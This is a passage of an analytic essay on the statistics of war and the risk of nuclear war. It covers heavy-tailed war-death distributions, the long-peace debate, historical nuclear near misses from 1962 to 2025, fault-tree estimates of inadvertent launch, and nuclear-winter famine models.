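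Odds that long would require great powers to have fought each other about 14 times a century before 1945, seven times as often as in Clare's count. Pinker's baseline includes many smaller wars, which were common in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Great-power wars had become rarer long before 1945, so nuclear weapons can't explain all of the contrast he found.

### Why the average war is misleading

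The median of the 95 wars killed about 8,000 people in battle. The mean is about 334,000 because a few wars were enormous. World War II alone accounts for more than half of the battle deaths, and without it the mean would drop to about 161,000.

Statisticians call this a heavy tail. Human heights don't have one, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Clauset imagines an America where heights still average 1.7 metres but follow the same kind of distribution as war deaths. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who passed these people one by one would see only very short ones for a long time, and could easily conclude that giants no longer existed.

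People have mistaken a long peace for a decline in war before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of prediction methods, quotes the nineteenth-century historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought wars had been growing rarer for a very long period. His evidence included almost forty years of peace before the Crimean War.

### The dispute over the long peace

Clauset tested whether the peace since World War II could be due to chance. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the largest quarter of the 95 wars. There were 19 of these between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the wars' real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real list, so the chance that any given war would be large never changed. In 62% of these histories,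 at least one stretch of 64 years or more had five or fewer large wars.

The test is easy to pass because the quiet stretch can fall anywhere in the record. If large wars had arrived at random at their average rate, the chance of five or fewer in the particular 64 years after 1939 would have been about 15%, or about 5% at the average rate before 1940. But people picked out this period because they had noticed it was peaceful, which *Forecasting* compares to a Texan firing at a wall and then drawing the target around the holes.

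Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 to be strong evidence of change. If there had been no large wars since 2003, the date would come only a few decades sooner. He concludes that the risk of war may have changed since 1945, but not dramatically. That conclusion covers wars between any two states, and great powers fought each other in so few of the 95 wars that a sharp drop in great-power war would barely affect the result.

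Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Those with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied so much that 60 years without one would not prove that such wars had become rarer. When they scaled past deaths up to match today's world population, the average gap fell to 35 years. Many of the early figures are very uncertain. The usual figure of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high, because it rests partly on tax records and fewer officials may have been left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis with other estimates and with some wars missing, and the shape of the distribution hardly changed.

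They say in one passage that the data favour neither change nor constancy, but elsewhere claim to refute the idea that the world has become more peaceful. Their test supports only the first claim.

The table compares these results. The figures for Cirillo and Taleb assume that wars arrive at random with the average gaps they report.

| Test | Wars counted | Chance of so quiet a period if the risk never changed | Quiet years needed to get below 5% |
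|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | All wars between great powers since 1495 | 0.1% (65 years, one war) | Already passed |
| 80,000 Hours | Great-power wars, at two a century | 20% (80 years) | 148 |
| Clauset | Large wars between states since 1823 | 62% (64 years, anywhere in the record) | About 160, at the post-war rate |
| Cirillo and Taleb, actual deaths | Conflicts with 5 million deaths | 52% (60 years) | 279 |
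| Cirillo and Taleb, scaled to population | Conflicts with the equivalent of 5 million deaths today | 18% (60 years) | 104 |

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how readily states start fighting, regardless of the fight's size. He counted clashes in which both sides used force and compared them with the number of pairs of states that could plausibly have fought, giving more weight to neighbours and great powers. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. He told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that the rate had dropped at the end of the Cold War but that he could find no downward trend over 200 years in how often wars happen or how deadly they are.

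This counts against Pinker's view that people and governments have become more peaceful in general. It counts less against the case for deterrence, because someone who accepts the stability–instability paradox would expect nuclear-armed states to have many small clashes and no big wars.

Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat objected that nobody should rule out a change without directly comparing the years before and after it. Fagan and colleagues used an algorithm to find when the distribution of war deaths shifted, instead of choosing the dates in advance. They first tested it on artificial data with a heavy tail. In the real data it found breaks at around 1910 and 1950, with less consistent ones in the 1830s and around 1994. So the decades after 1950 differ from the 40 years before them. But if the early twentieth century was an unusually violent interruption, the post-war years may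 be a return to normal rather than a new kind of peace.

In *Pi-Change*, Jacobs and Chen (2026) found breaks at 1913 and 1946. This adds little evidence, because they used the same database and built into their algorithm the assumption that breaks near 1914 and 1939 were likely. Both studies also include civil and colonial wars, so we can't learn much from either about great powers in particular.

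Some of the disagreement comes from whether to divide deaths by population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds little sign of a decline in battle deaths per war, but does find one relative to population. Miles Williams, in *Is War Less Deadly?*, finds the same pattern in a newer dataset. Pinker prefers the adjusted figures because they reflect one person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that they assume wars grow in step with the world's population, which would imply that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. Even a real fall in deaths need not mean that states are less willing to fight, because a larger share of casualties now survive. Williams cites the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who points out that armies used to have about three wounded soldiers for each one killed and now have closer to ten.

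### Could a war kill everyone?

Braumoeller also used the sizes of past wars to estimate how large future wars could get. 80,000 Hours reports that, under his model, any new war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. If there were 50 wars over the next century, the total risk would be about 1.5%.

The calculation relies on a power law, a type of heavy tail in which each tenfold increase in size makes a war rarer by the same factor. Clauset's fit to the same database shows how it works:

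- Just over half of the wars, 51 of the 95, had more than about 7,000 battle deaths. Above that size, every tenfold increase makes a war about 3.4 times rarer.
- A war at least as large as World War II then has a chance of about 1 in 114.
- Eight billion deaths is about 480 times as many, which makes such a war a further 26 times rarer, or about 1 in 3,000.

That is close to Braumoeller's figure, but small changes in the slope of the curve greatly affect the estimate. Within Clauset's margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 8,000.

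Other curves fit the known wars about as well as the power law does, but give very different estimates for wars larger than any on record. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to annual war deaths. The power law gave a 0.0122% annual chance of extinction, while the median across all the curves was about one in 15 trillion. Clare replied that his own earlier estimates, which used the power law, had been too high, but that one in 15 trillion was absurdly low for a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads. The median also ignores how high the most worrying estimates are. If the power law had just a 1 in 111 chance of being right and every other curve gave zero, the annual risk would still be about one in 900,000. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much weight the power law is given, and the war record isn't enough to settle that.

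Choosing a different curve would not solve the other problems. Many of the wars were fought with horses and cannon, and none was a nuclear war, so the data may understate how deadly modern weapons can be. Leaving out civilian deaths has the same effect. On the other hand, governments would have strong reasons to stop a war long before it killed everyone, and armies would struggle to reach people in remote places. The model also gives a border clash between two small states the same chance of ending humanity as a war between the United States and China. Clare thinks 1.5% is too high, which seems right, but a better figure can't be derived from the same calculation.

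Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, tracked battle deaths year by year in wars from 1946 to 2008. The largest wars generally grew large by escalating, not by starting out intense or lasting unusually long. In any further year of fighting, a war had about a 10% chance of doubling in intensity and a 1% chance of growing tenfold or more. Large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states were as likely to escalate as to shrink, however large they had become.

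If that holds for great powers, leaders who expect a short, limited war are taking a bigger risk than they realise. The finding also fits poorly with the idea that fighting helps each side settle by showing it how strong the other is. Clauset and colleagues suggest that commitment problems may be more important than theorists have assumed. But their data covered only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars between states. A nuclear threat might also make leaders stop where earlier ones carried on.

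### Do rivals fight more than other states?

None of these tests separates rivals from other states, but two groups of researchers have drawn up lists of rivalries that do. Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), count two states as enduring rivals if they have had at least six military disputes over at least 20 years. About one in twenty of the pairs with any dispute qualified, but those pairs fought about half of the wars since 1816.

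William Thompson identified rivals by reading diplomatic histories to find out which states' leaders saw each other as threatening competitors and enemies. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (2007), Thompson, Michael Colaresi and Karen Rasler found that these rivals were on opposite sides in about three quarters of the wars since 1816 and more than nine in ten of those since 1945.

Both methods have a hindsight problem. Diehl and Goertz can label two states enduring rivals only after many disputes, so their count of wars between enduring rivals includes early wars fought before anyone could have applied the label. Thompson's approach avoids this in principle, but historians write more about hostility that ended in war. Even so, the link between rivalry and war is too strong to come from labelling alone.

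Showing that rivalry causes the wars is harder, because a territorial dispute could cause both. By one count that 80,000 Hours cites, 88% of wars between 1816 and 1980 began between neighbours. Two neighbours that claim the same province are likely to become rivals, build up their armies and eventually fight. If the dispute over the province is the real cause, ending the rivalry without settling it might change very little. Comparing the same two states before and after their rivalry helps somewhat, because their geography stays the same. But rivalries tend to end when a dispute is resolved or a government falls, and either could bring peace by itself.

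### Do arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Wallace had split each world war into many separate disputes between pairs of states, so a few huge wars supplied most of his cases. Diehl's 1983 reply combined these disputes and measured military build-ups differently. It found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides led to war, and that ten of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them. Susan Sample tried to reconcile the two in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and found that build-ups did make war more likely. Her later work found this effect among major powers before World War II but not after. Nuclear weapons may explain the change,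 but so few major-power disputes since 1945 have become wars that it could be due to chance.

All of these studies start with disputes that had already happened, so they miss any arms race that deterred a rival from starting one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison dealt with this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by following the states Thompson classed as rivals every year, whether or not they had a dispute. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely than other rivals to have disputes and to go to war.

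This is the best evidence of the group that arms races fail to keep the peace, but it can't show that they cause war, because governments arm fastest when they already expect to fight. If that explains the whole link between arms races and war, an arms-control treaty would remove a sign that war is coming without making war less likely.

### Do nuclear-armed pairs fight less?

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus found that two states with nuclear weapons were far less likely to fight a war than two states without them, though more likely to have smaller clashes. When only one side had nuclear weapons, war was more likely.

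Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged the method in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They wrote that the earlier results, taken literally, implied that nuclear-armed pairs of states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. The figure is so extreme because the data contain almost no wars between such pairs. When a group contains no wars at all, standard regression can't estimate its risk of war and may return an arbitrary, enormous effect. Using methods designed for rare events, Bell and Miller found no statistically significant difference between nuclear-armed pairs and other pairs in the chance of war.

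That does not show that nuclear weapons make no difference. The United States and the Soviet Union both had them from 1949 to 1991 and never went to war. Even if the annual risk of war had been almost 7%, they would have had a 5% chance of avoiding it for those 42 years, so their record alone rules out very little. Adding more nuclear-armed pairs helps less than it seems, because many of them, such as Britain and France, had no reason to fight anyway. A single war can also change the result, and the Correlates of War list counts the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil as a war.

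War statistics probably understate how much nuclear weapons prevent war. States with dangerous enemies have the strongest reasons to build them, so pairs of nuclear-armed states should fight more than average if the weapons have no effect. Bell and Miller found that they fight no more than other pairs, so the weapons may be preventing some wars.

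## What the record of nuclear crises and false alarms shows

War statistics can't show how likely a nuclear war is, so analysts also study near misses, incidents that could plausibly have led to nuclear use. How dangerous a near miss was depends on how many more things would have had to go wrong, and archival work has changed that assessment for several famous cases.

### 27 October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. By 27 October, American nuclear forces were one step short of readiness for war, and that day Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

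Another U-2 had left Alaska at midnight, local time, to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. The journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) reconstructed the flight from government records and the journals of its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby. The northern lights kept Maultsby from navigating by the stars, and his compass was useless so close to the Pole. He crossed into Soviet airspace at about noon, Washington time, more than 1,000 miles off course, and at least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down.

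Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, knew where Maultsby was because it was intercepting Soviet air-defence signals. It did not tell him because that could have revealed the interception. A navigator in Alaska separately asked Maultsby whether he could see the sunrise. He could not, which meant he was far to the west. Navigators told him to turn left, while an unknown voice on the radio, probably Soviet, told him to turn right.

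Two American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect the U-2 pilot. The Soviet fighters failed to bring him down, and he ran out of fuel and glided to an Alaskan airstrip. Records published by the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute in Washington, show that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, learned of the flight only after the plane had left Soviet airspace. He told President Kennedy four minutes later and recalled another U-2 already on its way to the Pole. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. An air force general remembered McNamara shouting that the president must use the hotline to Moscow, but this is wrong, because the two governments set up the hotline only after the crisis.

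That night the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, exhausted its batteries and surfaced among the American ships hunting it. Evidence gathered by the National Security Archive (2022) points to a more confused episode than the popular account, in which the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, vetoed it. When Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, searchlights blinded him and aircraft fired past the boat. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, realised that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

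Ketov was not on board, and none of the B-59 officers who later confirmed the order had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but in his only known public talk, in 1997, he did not describe any such order or his own part in stopping it. He did concede that the captain could have dived on instinct and believed he was at war. Because Arkhipov wanted to protect the navy's reputation, this admission is probably the most trustworthy part of the evidence. It shows that a nuclear-armed captain could easily have misread what was happening, but not that he came within seconds of firing.

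### The autumn of 1983

Relations were again very bad in 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet controllers had mistaken it for an American spy plane that had been flying nearby. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, notes that the pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft but this did not raise alarm on the ground.

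On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were fifty-fifty. He reported a false alarm because radar showed nothing, a first strike was unlikely to consist of five missiles from one base, and he knew from weeks of debugging the system's computer that the system was unreliable. The satellites had picked up reflected sunlight.

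Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though popular accounts credit him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. His superiors, the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would all have had to act on the warning. The Soviet military probably also required radar confirmation, which would never have come. Some experts think the satellites may have alerted the General Staff automatically, in which case Petrov's job was to advise it.

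In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. Many historians came to believe that Soviet leaders had suspected a real attack and considered striking first. Their sources included Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, and a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015) treated the release of that review as proof that the scare was real.

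In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles compared this story with archives from the Soviet Union and its allies and found little to support it. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covered it in barely more than a page. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, spent its next meeting on domestic business. Some Soviet air and missile units did go on alert, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. Soviet leaders would hardly have ended it then if they had feared that the exercise disguised a real attack.

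Some records remain closed, and Andropov was working from his sickbed, so important conversations could have left no trace. Miles answers that the men Andropov would have consulted later denied any war scare, and that his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. This is strong evidence against a plan to strike first, but weaker evidence about what local commanders might have done. American intelligence released in 2021 indicates that one Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. American officers chose not to raise their own alert in response, avoiding a step that could have made the situation worse.

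### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than any of the roughly 600 rockets launched there before. It looked on Russian radar like a missile fired from an American submarine, and Russian planners feared that a single missile exploding at high altitude could blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified foreign embassies of the launch in writing five weeks earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators.

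The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which links Russia's leader to his commanders, for the first time. In dramatic retellings, he had minutes to decide whether to destroy the United States. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares such accounts with Russian ones, which are mostly calmer. One former Russian diplomat accepted that the alarm reached the briefcase but wrote that it reportedly never reached the missile crews. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that it reached Yeltsin at all and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russia was fighting badly in Chechnya, and its government had reason to remind the West of its arsenal. Podvig also says that Russia's system is not designed to respond to a single missile, and he rates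 the danger at three out of ten. Former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress that there had been some kind of alert but "not a full strategic alert", according to the Nuclear Museum.

### More recent crises

Most records of recent crises are still secret. Three days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a "special mode of combat duty". American officials saw no matching movement of weapons, kept their own alert level unchanged and postponed a missile test. That autumn, as Russian troops retreated, American intelligence picked up discussions among Russian officers about using a tactical nuclear weapon. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of this, although American officials reported no sign that Russia was preparing to use such a weapon.

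Accidents also happened in the same months. On 29 September 2022 a Russian fighter fired a missile at a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea and missed. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, but the BBC reported a year later that the pilot had mistaken an ambiguous radio message for permission to fire. In November a missile killed two people in a Polish village. Early press reports blamed Russia, but within about a day Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

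India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck targets across Pakistan, including an air base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting had been scheduled. The two countries agreed a ceasefire the same day. Neither is known to have prepared nuclear weapons for use, so the announcement may have been a signal of the kind Schelling described.

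### Does tension make accidents more dangerous?

80,000 Hours says that leaders were more likely to read accidents as hostile when tension was high. The best test would give people the same warning in calm and tense times, but researchers can do that only in simulated crises. History offers rough comparisons, such as two false alarms described in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan's study of accidents in the American nuclear forces. On 28 October 1962, a New Jersey radar station reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because operators had confused a test tape with a real object. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack.

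| Incident | Relations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Test tape, 1962 | Very tense | Officers waited, and no explosion came |
| Training tape, 1979 | Calmer | Fighters took off; officers checked the sensors and found no attack |
| Korean airliner, 1983 | Tense | Soviet fighter shot it down |
| Satellite alarm, 1983 | Tense | Duty officer and General Staff dismissed it |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Calm | Alarm went higher, possibly to the president |
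| Indian missile fired into Pakistan by mistake, 2022 | Fairly calm | Pakistan protested but did not retaliate |
| British surveillance plane, 2022 | Tense | Russian pilot fired at it |

Missile warnings show nearly the opposite pattern to the one the claim implies. Petrov's alarm, in a tense year, went less far up the chain of command than the Norwegian rocket warning did in a calm one. However, the cases also differ because the Norwegian warning came from a real rocket, while the missiles reported in 1983 did not exist. Chatham House argues that mistrust made the 1983 warning more believable, while Miles takes its quick dismissal as a sign that the General Staff did not expect an attack. The outcome supports Miles's view, though the generals knew Petrov's judgement when they decided.

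The evidence for the claim is stronger lower down the chain of command. Savitsky, the Soviet controllers in 1983 and the Russian pilot in 2022 all faced an ambiguous situation at close range, and all seem to have assumed the worst. Even this evidence is mixed, because Soviet fighters also fired on a stray Korean airliner in 1978, when relations were better.

Tension can also raise the danger without changing anyone's state of mind. The warships were harassing B-59 only because of the blockade, and by Sagan's account the fighters sent to meet Maultsby carried nuclear missiles only because of the alert. Crises may lower the standard of proof too. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) cites research by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, on how American warning staff judged whether an attack was under way. The staff gave equal weight to satellites, radar and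 intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two that indicated an attack were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough. Staff could even count a sensor that stopped working as a sign of attack.

### From incidents to probabilities

The main paper to which that appendix belongs, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), uses a fault tree to turn such records into an annual risk. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. As in Hellman's estimate, the probabilities of steps that must all occur multiply. Where any one event is enough, the rates add. The disaster here is a war in which American or Russian leaders wrongly believe they are under attack and launch what they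 think is a counterattack. Most of the modelled risk follows four steps:

1. A sensor gives a false warning. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year in the United States from 1977 to 1983.
2. Another kind of sensor seems to confirm it. In the same years this happened either twice a year or not at all.
3. Officers consider the warning serious enough to put to the country's leader. No American case is known, and the model counts the Norwegian rocket as the one Russian case.
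4. The leader decides to launch.

The model also includes false alarms set off by nuclear terrorism, which add little to the total. In a crisis, a single unconfirmed warning can go to the leader if staff can't explain it in time. If they need y minutes on average and have w minutes, the chance that they run out of time is e^(−w/y) in the model. With central estimates of 3.5 minutes to explain a warning and 16 minutes for Russia to respond to land-based missiles, the chance is about 1%. A warning of a missile from a submarine near the coast leaves almost no time, so the chance is close to 100%. Keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's shores would cut the model's median risk by about two thirds.

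The last step, a leader's decision to launch, is mostly guesswork. For a crisis, the model treats every probability of launch from zero to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%. For calm periods, the average falls to about 33% because of one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which a leader did not launch. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, no leader has faced the decision in a calm period, and the average goes back up to 50%. The model's estimate of the risk would then rise because a near miss had been debunked.

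Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from their ranges:

| Assumption | Median annual risk | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in crises | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

About half of the 2% mean comes from crises, although the inputs imply that only about one day in 640 falls during a crisis. In the model, a crisis day is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. This ratio follows from the model's assumptions about sensors and leaders, and there are too few real incidents to check it.

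The top of the range, 7% a year, is hard to reconcile with history, because it would have given the world only a 6% chance of getting from 1975 to 2013 without such a war. But the model also leaves out some dangers, including a commander who uses a nuclear weapon without orders, as Savitsky might have done. A later paper, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), covers 14 routes to nuclear war and collects 60 historical incidents. It notes that experts disagree about how close such incidents came to nuclear war.

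### Luck or safeguards?

In a 2014 report for Chatham House, Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani argued that the world has been lucky. They wrote that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often disobeying protocol. Pelopidas later argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that governments mistake good outcomes for proof of control and so become overconfident. Sagan objects that safeguards in a complicated system can themselves interact in ways nobody foresaw, as when a tape meant for testing a warning radar helped to produce a false warning.

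In *“On the Brink”—Really?*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

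Part of this dispute is about what counts as good judgement. Petrov was on duty that night because he was covering for a sick colleague, but the Soviet military put a trained officer at that desk because machines make mistakes, and he did what Tertrais would expect of a careful professional. A fairer test is whether someone else in the same post would probably have done the same. Another officer in Petrov's place may well have, since his superiors agreed at once and radar would have shown nothing. B-59 looks much more like luck, because Arkhipov happened to be travelling on that submarine and a blocked stairway gave him time to act.

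The absence of nuclear war doesn't show which side is right. If each of Tertrais's 49 cases had carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the world would still have had a 61% chance of getting through all of them. An average chance of just under 6% per case would have left about a 5% chance of no war, so the record can't quite rule it out at the usual 5% threshold. Tertrais could be right that most incidents were far from war, and the total risk could still have been substantial.

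### The histories nobody can study

The lists of cases are also incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that governments keep many incidents secret, so the known close calls can help set a lower limit on the risk. The submarine commanders hid the B-59 incident for decades. But a list can exaggerate the danger if it includes incidents, such as Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket, that look much less alarming once the archives open.

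Survivorship bias is harder to correct. If a nuclear war would kill everyone, only people in worlds that had avoided one could study the subject. They would find no nuclear war in their history, and every near miss would have ended well, even if their world was very dangerous, had poor safeguards and had survived by luck.

A nuclear war would probably leave some historians alive, which weakens the survivorship bias. Suppose the annual risk is 1%, and a war would leave a tenth as many historians as there would otherwise be. The chance of 80 years without war is about 45%, but across all the ways history could have gone, about 89% of historians would look back on a peaceful record. At an annual risk of 0.1%, about 99% would. Eighty years of peace is about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, which would normally be evidence for the lower risk. But because most historians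 would look back on peace in either case, the record hardly helps to tell the two risks apart.

Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way. Some hold that people should also give more weight to possibilities that would produce more observers. A safer world is more likely to have historians looking back on 80 peaceful years. Giving it more weight for that reason exactly cancels the bias, so on this view the long peace is as reassuring as it first appears.

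## What climate models say about nuclear war

The number of people who would survive a nuclear war depends largely on harvests, including those in countries far from the fighting. Burning cities produce soot, which rain washes out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But soot that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, can last for years, spread around the world and block sunlight. Scientists have called the resulting cold "nuclear winter" since the 1980s, and they still disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

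### From warheads to hunger

Modellers estimate famine deaths in seven steps, each of which uses the result of the one before.

| Step | What scientists have measured | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads used | Rough size of each arsenal | How many explode, and over which targets |
| Cities burned | A firestorm in Hiroshima, none in Nagasaki | How modern cities would burn |
| Soot produced | Smoke from forest fires | Fuel per square metre, and soot from burning buildings |
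| Soot lofted | Forest-fire smoke in the stratosphere | Height of city plumes, and how much soot rain removes |
| Sunlight and warmth lost | Cooling after volcanic eruptions | Size, shape and coating of soot particles |
| Crops lost | Harvests in recent climates | Response to sudden, severe cold |
| People without food | Pre-war diets, trade and animal feed | Trade, rationing and adaptation after the war |

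The amount of soot is the product of several numbers, so errors in them multiply. Suppose that a bomb burns 13 square kilometres, about the area that burned in Hiroshima, that each square metre holds 200 kilograms of fuel, and that 2% of the fuel becomes soot. One fire makes 52,000 tonnes of soot, and a hundred fires make 5.2 million. If there were a tenth as much fuel and only a fifth of the soot reached the stratosphere, about 0.1 million tonnes would end up there.

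The effect on climate depends heavily on whether the fires merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises in a single strong column and can carry smoke very high. Forest fires provide some evidence that soot can rise by itself once it is high enough. Sunlight heated the smoke from large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 and lifted it high into the stratosphere. These fires each produced between 6,000 and 20,000 tonnes of soot, but even the smallest war in the best-known famine study involves at least 250 times as much. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who helped develop the nuclear winter theory, says in the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

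### The 2022 famine estimates

Researchers compare newer work with that famine study, by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022). It models five wars between India and Pakistan, and one in which the United States and its allies fight Russia and warheads also hit China.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
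| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 (US–Russian war) | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia and colleagues put the soot into a climate model, then fed the resulting temperature, sunlight and rainfall into models of crops and fisheries. At its coldest, farmland was 1.5°C cooler after the smallest war and almost 15°C cooler after the largest. The world was about 5°C colder than today in the last ice age. Calories from the main crops were 7% lower over the first five years after the smallest war, and about 90% lower in the third and fourth years after the largest.

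To estimate how many people would die from the lost crops, the study assumes that people eat all stored food in the first year and that international trade in food stops. It also assumes that half of the grain normally fed to animals goes to people. Each country then keeps as many people alive as its food allows, and everyone else gets no food.

The deaths in the smallest war result from the ban on trade. With half the animal feed going to people, the world in that scenario has 13.5% more calories for people to eat than it had in 2010. The 255 million who die starve because their own countries grow too little food and cannot import more. The study's baseline implies that stopping trade in 2010, with no war and no change in diets, would have left about 350 million people without food. If countries shared food equally, households wasted none and people ate all the grain now fed to animals,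 there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, but not with 150 million tonnes.

Two of the inputs also look high. India and Pakistan have fewer than 400 warheads between them, and most probably yield well below 100 kilotons, so the claim that their war could kill more than two billion people is based on arsenals they don't yet have. Russia and the United States together had 3,566 deployed warheads in January 2026, so firing 4,400 would mean using some from storage.

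### The Los Alamos challenge

The smallest scenario in the table goes back to 2007, when Toon, the Rutgers climate scientist Alan Robock and others calculated that a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities would cool the world for years. Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, modelled the same scenario in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire instead of assuming how high the smoke would go, and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. In their simulation, temperatures changed only briefly, mainly around the Arctic, and there was no nuclear winter.

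Robock, Toon and their colleague Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated a fire in the wrong kind of place. The fire was in a suburban part of Atlanta, with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and it never became a firestorm. Los Alamos then ran the simulation with more fuel, reaching more than 700 kilograms per square metre, and still found little soot in the stratosphere. Critics find this hard to reconcile with photographs of smoke towering over Hiroshima, though such photographs don't show how much soot the smoke contained.

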